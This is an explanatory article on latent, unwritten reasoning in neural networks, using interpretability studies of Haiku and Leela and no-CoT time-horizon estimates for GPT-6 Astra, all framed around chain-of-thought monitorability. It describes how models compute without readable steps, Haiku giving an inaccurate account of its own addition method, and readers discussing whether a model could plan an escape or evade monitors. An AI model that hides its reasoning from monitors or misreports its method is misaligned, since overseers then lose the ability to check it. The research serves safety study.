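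To test whether Haiku does too, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only in certain contexts, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or state capitals. The researchers traced how features in the copy affected one another, then tested the resulting diagram on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is close to the ideal test of swapping 282 for 292, because changing the intermediate result changed the answer as predicted.

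The diagram showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the first and third outcomes can occur in the same answer.

In a medical example, Haiku was given a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had to suggest one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active before it answered, although the description didn't mention the condition. With those features suppressed, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The latent step here is a diagnosis, which a doctor would want to see.

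Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are successes and may not be typical. No one observed an earlier Haiku writing "Texas" and a later one leaving it out, so the examples show that latent steps exist in a commercial model, but not that the model used to write them out.

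*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's written steps with meaningless placeholders. They could still recover the missing steps from the model's deeper layers with a logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to see what the network would have produced at that point.

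A network may not always go neatly from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that later items in such a chain are often easier to read from the activations than earlier ones, even in the first layers, so Austin might be detectable before Texas. The paper's interventions suggest that this early recall can bias the final answer, especially in weaker models and on longer chains. If so, an inspector may not find the steps in the order the network used them.

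### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks such as AlphaZero's learn to reproduce the conclusion of a search that explicitly examines many future moves. The network might do this by recognising promising patterns on the board, without considering any future moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied only the network, which had learned from the searches of an earlier version. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The network has to output only the first move, but it could represent the rook's later move to h4 to work out that the sacrifice succeeds.

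Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test the squares one by one. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied one square's activations from the altered position into a run on the original. Replacing the activations for the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect, over 22,500 puzzles, large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for squares not directly involved had much less effect.

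They then switched off one of about 1.5 million numbers, which carries information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

This study provides the most thorough causal evidence of the three. However, the researchers chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because these were most likely to need look-ahead. They also followed only one line of play in each position, whereas a search compares many. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how much it does so varies greatly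 with the position.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used features similar to Haiku's on a newer version of Leela. They found that its evaluations of different candidate moves run largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and rated another move higher. The researchers traced the low probability to features that overweighted defending against threats near a pawn.

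### When a latent step doesn't determine the answer

A network can compute the right step and still give the wrong answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a logit lens to the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move was the network's first choice in a middle layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead still worked normally in these positions, and the same tests as before found the future moves. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

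Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers biased the network toward safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the activations to counter this bias, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An inspector who found the winning line in those positions by examining only the middle layers would have predicted the wrong move.

Even a model with dedicated slots for latent steps may not put anything useful in them. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion weights to reason about chess positions in the style of Coconut. Reinforcement learning then raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing all its latent steps with one fixed vector, or with random noise of the same size, did not change that share. Removing them reduced it slightly, and only setting them to exactly zero reduced it drastically.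 The content of the latent steps evidently didn't cause the improvement, which Kshirsagar attributes to changes in the weights. But the model still played illegal moves in 39% of positions, so there may not have been much good reasoning to find.

Intermediate results can also be harder to find on harder problems, where an inspector would need them more. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, which trains latent steps to imitate a teacher's reasoning, on problems where each result feeds into the next. Using probes and activation patching, the researchers found the expected intermediate results on short problems. On longer ones, the model computed only some of the later results, and on the hardest ones they found no sign of latent reasoning.

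### Adding 36 and 59 without carrying

Haiku's arithmetic shows how a different method can produce the right answer. At school, people learn to compute 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5, carrying 1, and adding 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues found two sets of features working in parallel instead:

- One estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get a total near 92.
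- The other works out the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get a number that ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together are enough to determine the answer. The second set of features works like an addition table for single digits, but the researchers found no step in which the model carries a 1.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is valid, but they had traced a different one. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, and learned to do addition through a separate effect of training. Ericsson and Simon argue that people likewise infer an answer when asked about steps they never attended to.

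The researchers tested the causal role of the addition features on a different text, an academic citation. Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active, because 36 + 1959 = 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit.

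This is good evidence that Haiku adds in an unfamiliar way, but not that it once carried digits and later stopped. Bai and colleagues' network may be a better example of a change in method, because it trained on solutions containing numbers like 282 but ended up using products of single digits. A monitor would face the same difficulty in either case, because the steps that people expect and the model can recite may not be the ones to look for.

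### Answering from the pattern of a question

A shortcut can get most answers right without computing the intermediate results at all. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as this:

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. What is c?

Working step by step gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. But one can also ignore the letters and string the numbers together with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This works as long as no letter comes after a minus sign. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, the minus applies to everything that went into a, and one needs to know that a is 8 or reverse the signs of the earlier numbers. (The actual problems used arithmetic modulo 23, which wraps around like a clock to keep the numbers small.)

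The network's method depended on its training data. When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, it learned to work step by step, which is another clear example of the first outcome. It solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training, and 99% of those with six. Activation patching showed the effect of an early number passing from one equation to the next. When the researchers changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect faded at the point where the network would use that result, as expected if it was passing on the result and not the original numbers.

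When the equations came in random order, the network learned the shortcut instead. These are its results on five-step problems with the equations in the original order:

| Letters after a minus sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

About a quarter of the equations after the first had a letter after a minus sign, so a network that only combined the numbers would solve about 32% of five-step problems (0.75⁴). This network solved between 37% and 43%, depending on the order of the equations, so this shortcut seems to account for most of its success on these problems. On three-step problems it did better than the shortcut alone would allow, so it had probably learned something else as well.

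The step-by-step network's accuracy barely changed with the number of subtracted letters, even on seven-step problems. This counts against the explanation that subtracting a letter is simply harder.

Large commercial models had similar trouble when Lin and colleagues told them to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from almost 100% to about 30% as more letters came after minus signs. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted letters than on three-step problems with two. The researchers could not look inside GPT-4o, so their only evidence is its pattern of errors, and they had no step-by-step version of it for comparison. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

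The network has stored a link between how a problem looks and a way of answering it, which makes the values of a and b unnecessary. It still has to add and subtract, so the shortcut relies less purely on stored association than Haiku's direct route from Dallas to Austin.

More training can sometimes turn one outcome into another. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) notes that in some earlier experiments, networks learned to combine facts without writing steps only after "grokking", a sudden improvement on new problems that comes long after a network has mastered its training examples. Until then, a network may answer familiar questions correctly from memory, and its text would look the same before and after the change.

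### Chunking and gradient descent compared

Soar's chunks belong mostly to the third outcome, although some, like the general subtraction rule, keep a few intermediate facts. A neural network can lose the written step and continue to compute it. The two kinds of learning also differ in other ways that matter to an inspector:

| | Chunking in Soar | Gradient-based compression |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers learning | A result that passes from a substate to the original problem | An error, or a difference in reward, on a batch of examples |
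| What the system learns | One new rule | Small changes to many weights |
| Whether the old route survives | Yes, the original rules stay in memory | Sometimes, but training changes the weights it depends on |
| Whether people can read the new form | Yes, it is in the same language as the original rules | Partly, with special tools |
| Whether there is a record of the derivation | Yes, if the user turns on recording | No, though developers can keep earlier copies of the weights |
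| How errors generalise | To every situation that meets the rule's conditions | To situations that share some pattern with the training examples |

Soar can form a chunk after solving a problem once. *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* compares chunking with a method that learns a general concept from a single example and a theory of why it fits. Bai and colleagues' network, by contrast, needed 13 passes through 80,800 examples. However, Rosenbloom (1990) showed that chunking can also support learning from several examples when the system doesn't initially treat everything in its theory as true.

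What triggers learning matters more than the number of examples. Soar forms a chunk by summarising reasoning it has just carried out, but gradient descent adjusts a network's weights whether or not the network reasoned its way to the answer. A network's shortcut may therefore have no derivation to recover, much as some of MYCIN's physicians had learned rules without the reasons behind them.

The old and new routes can coexist in a network, as Haiku's two routes to Austin show. But an inspector can't switch off the new route as easily as a Soar user can block a chunk. Developers who kept a copy of the weights from before the change can run the old model on the same problem, although its other behaviour may differ too.

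The new form is also much harder to read. In the multiplication network, Bai and colleagues found the ten digits arranged in the activations like the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one face and the odd digits on the other. Finding this structure took considerable mathematical analysis, and the structure explains only part of how a very small network does one task.

The analogy is closest for errors. A Soar chunk becomes overgeneral when it omits something the original reasoning checked, such as whether milder repairs have failed. The shortcut in Lin and colleagues' network similarly lacks the condition that no letter comes after a minus sign. Both systems work well on familiar problems but give no warning when the shortcut does not fit a problem. In Soar, someone can find the missing condition by reading the rule, whereas Lin and colleagues had to infer it from thousands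 of answers. A network's errors can also be a matter of degree, as when Leela's bias toward safe play outweighs a winning sacrifice in some positions but not others.

The comparison with chunking helps explain why practice shortens reasoning and what can go wrong when it does. It is a poor guide to what the system still computes, because a network may retain more of the steps than a chunk does. It also makes the loss of checkable steps look easier to repair than it is in a network.

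### Whether gradient descent forms chunks at all

One could reject the analogy entirely because gradient descent has no chunks to compare. Each update changes a huge number of weights by a tiny amount. The network never acquires a rule for 47 × 36 at a single moment, and an inspector could not point to weights that contain only that rule.

This accurately describes how the network learns, but it doesn't settle what the network ends up with, because many small changes can add up to a distinct unit. Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature has some properties of a chunk. It responds to a particular combination of inputs and pushes the model towards a particular result. The model also reuses it. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in sums, journal citations and a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute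 45.

Haiku can also use such a result in a longer calculation, as Soar does when it builds one chunk from another. When Haiku is given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting 9, but other features indicate that a multiplication remains, and the model outputs 27.

This finding could be circular, because the researchers' tool describes the network in terms of separate features and so tends to find them. Their interventions reduce this worry, since replacing one feature changed the last digit of the year exactly as predicted. But the interventions do not show that everything the model has learned divides cleanly into separate features.

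Reinforcement learning changed many weights in Kshirsagar's chess model in a coordinated way. The training method allowed the change in each block of weights to go in up to 32 independent directions, but on average the change used the equivalent of only 2.5. In the block that changed most, one direction accounted for 89% of the change, measured by squared size. These results come from one model and a training method that already restricts changes to a few directions, and a direction in the weights is not a rule with conditions that someone can read.

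Networks seem to acquire reusable units, but these have unclear boundaries, and several often contribute to the same answer. A Soar user can print every chunk an agent has learned, while someone inspecting a network has to guess what it might have learned and then test for it.

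## How much models can now do without writing anything

Lindsey and colleagues had to build an approximate copy of the whole Haiku model to find its latent steps. It is simpler to measure how much work a model can do before it needs to write out its reasoning, because this doesn't require looking inside the network. Researchers stop the model from writing any reasoning, give it tasks of different lengths, and count how many it gets right. The results don't show how the model reached its answers.

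Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer has to write out long chains of reasoning. How much this helps a monitor depends on how much reasoning the model can do before it has to write anything down. If the limit were equivalent to a few seconds of human thought, even simple plans would show up in the text, but if it were half an hour, many plans would not.

### Turning success rates into minutes

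Researchers express this limit as a no-CoT time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same kind of measure for AI agents on software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines the length of a task as the time a human expert takes to complete it.

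To suppress the chain of thought, researchers turn off the model's written reasoning if it has a setting for that. Otherwise they tell it to answer immediately and check that it did. They then compare its results with human completion times, after correcting for guessing, since a model that picks at random from four options will be right a quarter of the time. Finally they fit a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

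p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and s sets how quickly p falls as t increases. The horizon h is the task length at which p equals ½.

Suppose a model tries 100 tasks at each of four lengths. These numbers are invented:

| Human time | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 75 | 3.0 |
| 4 minutes | 60 | 1.5 |
| 16 minutes | 43 | 0.75 |
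| 64 minutes | 27 | 0.37 |

Under the formula, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) equal (h/t)^s. They halve each time the tasks get four times longer, so s is 0.5. At one minute the odds are 3, so the square root of h is 3 and the horizon h is 9 minutes. On the same curve, the 80% horizon, where the odds are 4, is about 34 seconds.

To see how much the result depends on the particular tasks, researchers resample the benchmarks and questions at random thousands of times, repeating some and leaving out others. They refit the curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

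### Three minutes for GPT-5.5

The *Think Fast* study of June 2026 applied this method to many kinds of tasks. Its public benchmarks include school and graduate-level science, competition mathematics, sudoku, crosswords, chess puzzles, programming, hidden messages, and spotting sabotage by AI agents. Each benchmark has equal weight in the fit, so the 5,250 questions on causal reasoning count as much as the 188 on graduate-level science.

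In 31 of these benchmarks the answer is a single token, so the model has to produce it in one forward pass. Six others are a less strict test because they require longer answers, such as a computer program, and the model can store intermediate results in the program's earlier lines even if it writes no reasoning beforehand.

According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, *Think Fast* put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The study's median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. It estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

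### Astra on the same tasks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the team ran it on the 37 public benchmarks a few days later. They told it to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and it complied almost perfectly. These are some of the results without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
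| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. It got 97% on GSM1K, which resembles the GSM8K set of word problems. Mistral 7B reached only 51% on GSM8K after researchers gradually deleted its written steps during training. Astra didn't have that special training, but it is a far more capable model and the questions are different.

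In N-hop lookup, a model has to follow a chain of references, much as Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin. Astra answered every question correctly, with chains of up to ten links. It may not have carried out ten operations in sequence, because a network could in principle combine neighbouring links in pairs, then keep combining the results, and get through ten links in about four rounds.

The team tested the two models under different conditions. They gave Astra a different system prompt, chosen because it helped bring out unwritten reasoning, and collected one answer per question instead of the eight they collected from GPT-5.5. They also used Astra's lowest available reasoning setting, but turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5. They don't think these differences matter much, and a change of prompt seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

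### When the tasks are too easy

Astra's horizon was hard to estimate from its scores because many were close to the maximum. It scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Tests that a model nearly always passes provide little evidence of where it would begin to fail.

In a second example, a hypothetical model solves 94, 92, 89 and 85 of the tasks in the table of invented numbers. The formula would put its horizon at about seven weeks, even though none of the tasks takes a person more than 64 minutes. The model's success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer that the curve crosses 50% far outside the data. Small changes in the scores would move that crossing by weeks.

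On the 31 single-token benchmarks, the fit for Astra gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The median after resampling was 7.2 hours, and the upper end of the interval was far beyond the length of any task in the suite. The team did not believe these figures, so they added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had saturated, they got 9.2 minutes, which they think is probably too low. Overall, they think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

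The result depends heavily on how many hypothetical benchmarks they add and how long the tasks are:

| Hypothetical benchmarks, all scored 0% | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to unbounded |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, starting at 2 hours | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
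| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

The assumption barely affects the bottom of the interval but almost entirely determines the top. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data suggested a score of zero on two-hour tasks. The commenter would not have been surprised if Astra solved 60% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and thought the safest conclusion was that its horizon, if it had a well-defined one, was probably above 8 minutes.

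A member of the team replied that Astra already does badly on some short tasks, such as KenKen and sudoku, so it would presumably fail much longer ones of the same kind. That is reasonable, but Astra's failure on short puzzles also shows that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for Astra. The horizon from any single curve therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Adding long sudoku-like puzzles to the suite would shorten the horizon, and adding long lookup tasks would lengthen it.

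The 80% horizon depends much less on these choices, because the suite has many real tasks of about that length. It is 60 seconds without the hypothetical tasks and 90 seconds with them. On this measure, Astra is reliable without written steps only on tasks that would take a person a minute or so.

If Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, then in September 2026 it reached roughly the level that *Think Fast* had forecast for the end of the decade. The horizons alone can't establish a large improvement, because the interval for GPT-5.5 contains all of Astra's. Scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of one, because they require no assumptions about tasks that nobody ran.

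### From fifteen seconds to two and a half hours

The team also fitted a separate curve to each benchmark. Sixteen of them gave usable horizons, and these varied enormously:

| Task | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 2.6 hours |
| Linguistics puzzles | 32 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.7 minutes |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes |
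| Chess puzzles | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 17 seconds |
| KenKen | 15 seconds |

The median of the sixteen horizons is about 2 to 3 minutes. The person who ran the tests prefers to compare this median, rather than the pooled figure of 2.5 hours, with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. The median understates Astra's improvement because it excludes the benchmarks that were easiest for Astra, which have no usable horizon. This makes Astra look no better than its predecessor.

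The longest horizon in the table is for a task on which Astra did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.5. Astra caught 54% of the sabotage and GPT-5.5 caught 56%, both at a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The horizon is long because people take hours to do such tasks, but they may spend much of that time reading. A transformer processes all the tokens of a record in parallel, so the human hours don't correspond to hours of unwritten thought by the model.

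Astra's result on one planning puzzle is a reason not to read a 30-minute horizon as 30 minutes of hidden planning. Its horizon was only 17 seconds on Tower of London, a test psychologists use to measure planning, in which the player rearranges balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. That one puzzle can't settle how well Astra plans in general. Two other readers of the post, however, treated the horizon as time available for planning. One argued that even four minutes was enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to find out how. The other replied that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, though the trend was worrying.

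### The British estimate and the risk of contamination

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, put Astra's horizon on mathematics at 30 minutes. This is close to the 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41) that *Think Fast* found for competition mathematics.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes several limitations of AISI's work from OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests. AISI had limited time for testing and thought there was some chance that contamination had inflated the estimate. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers appeared in the model's training data, in which case the model may remember the answers. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives an expected horizon of about 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general capabilities. Those capabilities therefore don't explain the estimate of 30 minutes, but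 contamination might.

The agreement between the two estimates doesn't rule this out, because mathematics competitions publish their problems and memorised answers could have raised both. Outsiders also can't easily repeat AISI's measurement, since OpenAI does not offer the public a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off completely. The *Think Fast* team had to rely on instructing the model to answer at once.

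### Counting to 500 before answering

Models can also get better at answering without written reasoning if the prompt contains extra text that means nothing. The *Think Fast* team added a line of numbers to each question, counting from 1 up to some limit, and again told Astra to answer at once. Such filler tokens contain no information about the problem. Even so, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from its starting point of 77.1%:

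| Filler tokens | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | +6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | +9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

Astra made less than half as many mistakes with 500 filler tokens as with none. This is probably because the network computes separate activations for every token, and later tokens can use those of earlier ones, so more tokens allow more computation. For 47 × 36, the activations for one token might help compute 47 × 6 = 282 while those for another help compute 47 × 30 = 1410. The extra tokens let the network do more in parallel, but they don't add layers, so they don't increase the number of operations it can run one after another.

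The gains were smaller elsewhere. Accuracy improved by up to 3.7 points on graduate-level science and by up to 4.5 on Hash, a test the team classes as needing serial reasoning. N-hop lookup had no room to improve. On one test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, accuracy fell by 14 points with ten filler tokens and by less with 500. The team describes these as quick experiments, and three of the planned runs didn't finish because the team ran out of credits.

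The mathematics result is some evidence against the idea that Astra had simply memorised the answers from its training data. A model shouldn't need filler to produce a memorised answer, so Astra probably computed its answers to the problems it solved only with filler. The result also shows a problem with judging a chain of thought by whether the model needs it. If Astra did better with a line of counting than without it, removing the line would make the right answer less likely, yet a monitor reading the line could learn nothing about the method.

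The standard horizon may therefore understate what a model can do without readable steps. The team's estimates for Astra come from runs without filler, and better prompts might raise its scores further.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's November 2026 study looked for the causes of these improvements. It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in one. OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help.

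A base model is the network after pretraining, when it has learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text but has had no further training as an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i in a text of N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. These multiply to 1/256, whose fourth root is ¼. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

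Better prediction should go with better unwritten reasoning, because much of the text that people write gives results without the working. A model can predict the 1692 after "47 × 36 =" well only if it has already multiplied the numbers or memorized the answer. The same applies to the last line of a detective story or the diagnosis at the end of a case report. Training that lowers perplexity therefore rewards a network for whatever it can work out within a single pass.

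If this is right, the effect is harder for developers to avoid than a length penalty. They can stop penalizing long reasoning and still have a capable model, but predicting text better is the purpose of pretraining, and companies invest in larger models and better data partly to achieve it.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, collects further evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. It concludes that improvements in perplexity consistently make models better at unwritten reasoning and so harder to monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores for their pretrained models. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how those scores relate to its models' no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

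A correlation across finished models leaves some doubt about the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer and to have had more training after pretraining, any of which could improve unwritten reasoning. Lower perplexity may also partly reflect better memory for facts, which would raise scores on science questions without any additional reasoning. Comparing models that differ only in their pretraining would help separate these explanations. Comparisons between different companies' models need further care, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens.

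### Able to skip steps, or in the habit of skipping them

All these tests forbid the model to write its reasoning. A high score shows that the model doesn't need to write the steps, but not that it leaves them out when it is free to write. Astra scored 100% on arithmetic without written working, but if a user asks it for 47 × 36, it may still write the partial products 282 and 1410 out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues call propensity. A longer horizon weakens the other reason for expecting readable reasoning, which is that the model can't solve the task without writing the steps.

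Researchers have to examine what a model writes when nobody tells it to stop to find out what it omits in practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more direct evidence of a loss than any horizon. In its pre-release tests, AISI has also tracked several of the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

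A long horizon also does not show that training has moved particular steps from the text into the network. Astra may solve a competition problem through latent steps, by another method, or from memory, and its score would be the same in each case. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra does not show that Astra once wrote out steps it now computes silently, because the two models differ in too many other ways. A better test would follow a single model through training. At regular intervals, researchers would give it new problems, test it on each one with and without permission to write, and record which intermediate results disappeared from its writing as its accuracy without writing rose.

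## How much step-by-step work fits between written words

Test scores show how much a particular model can do without writing out its steps. A network's design also limits how much work it can do this way when each operation needs the result of the one before. Researchers can calculate this limit before training the network.

### Why writing a token allows more steps

A transformer with 60 layers can do many computations in parallel, but it has only 60 layers for sequential steps. Later tokens can use the activations stored for earlier ones, but as Wang, Cai and colleagues explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026), only higher layers can use a given layer's output. If the model is multiplying 47 by 36 and has worked out the partial product 282 by layer 40, it has 20 layers left to use that number, however many tokens come afterwards. If it writes the number down, the next forward pass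 takes it as input and can use all 60 layers. With 100 written tokens, the model could in principle do 6,000 layers of sequential work.

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which break a computation into simple operations. A circuit's size is its number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the output of the one before.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) considers transformers whose number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer. If the numbers inside the network also have a fixed number of bits, then without a chain of thought these transformers can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are problems that fixed-depth circuits of basic logic gates can solve, and they don't include deciding whether a long string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s.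 Earlier proofs made looser assumptions about precision and gave a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits can count and so can solve that problem.

A transformer of the same kind that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T operations can solve, provided its lists of activations get slightly longer as the input grows. Roughly, it can write down the output of one operation at each step. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on problems that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The improvement was especially large for networks with few layers.

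According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute if the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which would mean about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, a transformer with such a short chain still couldn't decide in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. A chain that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

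These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish the longest multiplication that a 60-layer model can do without writing out intermediate steps. Even when a solution is mathematically possible, training may never produce it.

### Eight links in three rounds

A task that looks sequential may not need many steps in sequence. Suppose there are nine boxes, A to I. Each of the first eight contains a note naming the next box, and the note in box I names box I itself. Someone who starts at A and follows the notes reaches I after eight steps.

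The boxes could instead all update their notes at once. In each round, every box looks at the box its own note names and copies the note it finds there:

| | Note in A | Note in C | Note in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | B | D | F |
| After round 1 | C | E | G |
| After round 2 | E | G | I |
| After round 3 | I | I | I |

Each round doubles the length of the jump, from one link to two, four and eight. A chain of n links takes about log₂ n rounds, so eight links take three rounds and 1,024 links take ten. This requires extra work in parallel, because every box needs a lookup in every round. An inspector who watched only box A would see B, C, E and I, but never D, F, G or H.

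Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, applied the same idea to any machine that has a fixed set of states, reads symbols one at a time, and changes state according to a rule. A light switch is one example, with the states "on" and "off" and the symbols "press" and "wait". One could find its state after press, wait, press, press by going through the sequence in order, or by working out what each pair of symbols does. The first pair flips the switch and the second leaves it as it was, so all four together flip it. A network can combine every pair in a long sequence at once, then combine the results.

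"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can track any finite-state machine, meaning one that reads symbols in order and updates its state after each, over T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T, without becoming unreasonably wide. Many machines need even fewer layers. For a light switch that flips with each press, one layer is enough, because it can count the presses and check whether the total is odd. For a large family of machines called solvable, which one can build out of counters that wrap around and memory cells that reset, the number of layers doesn't depend on T, although the network may have to be extremely wide if the machine has many states.

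Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is a problem outside this family. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do it for sequences of every length, unless TC⁰ equals the class NC¹, which seems unlikely. But the doubling method still works, so 1,000 swaps would take about ten rounds.

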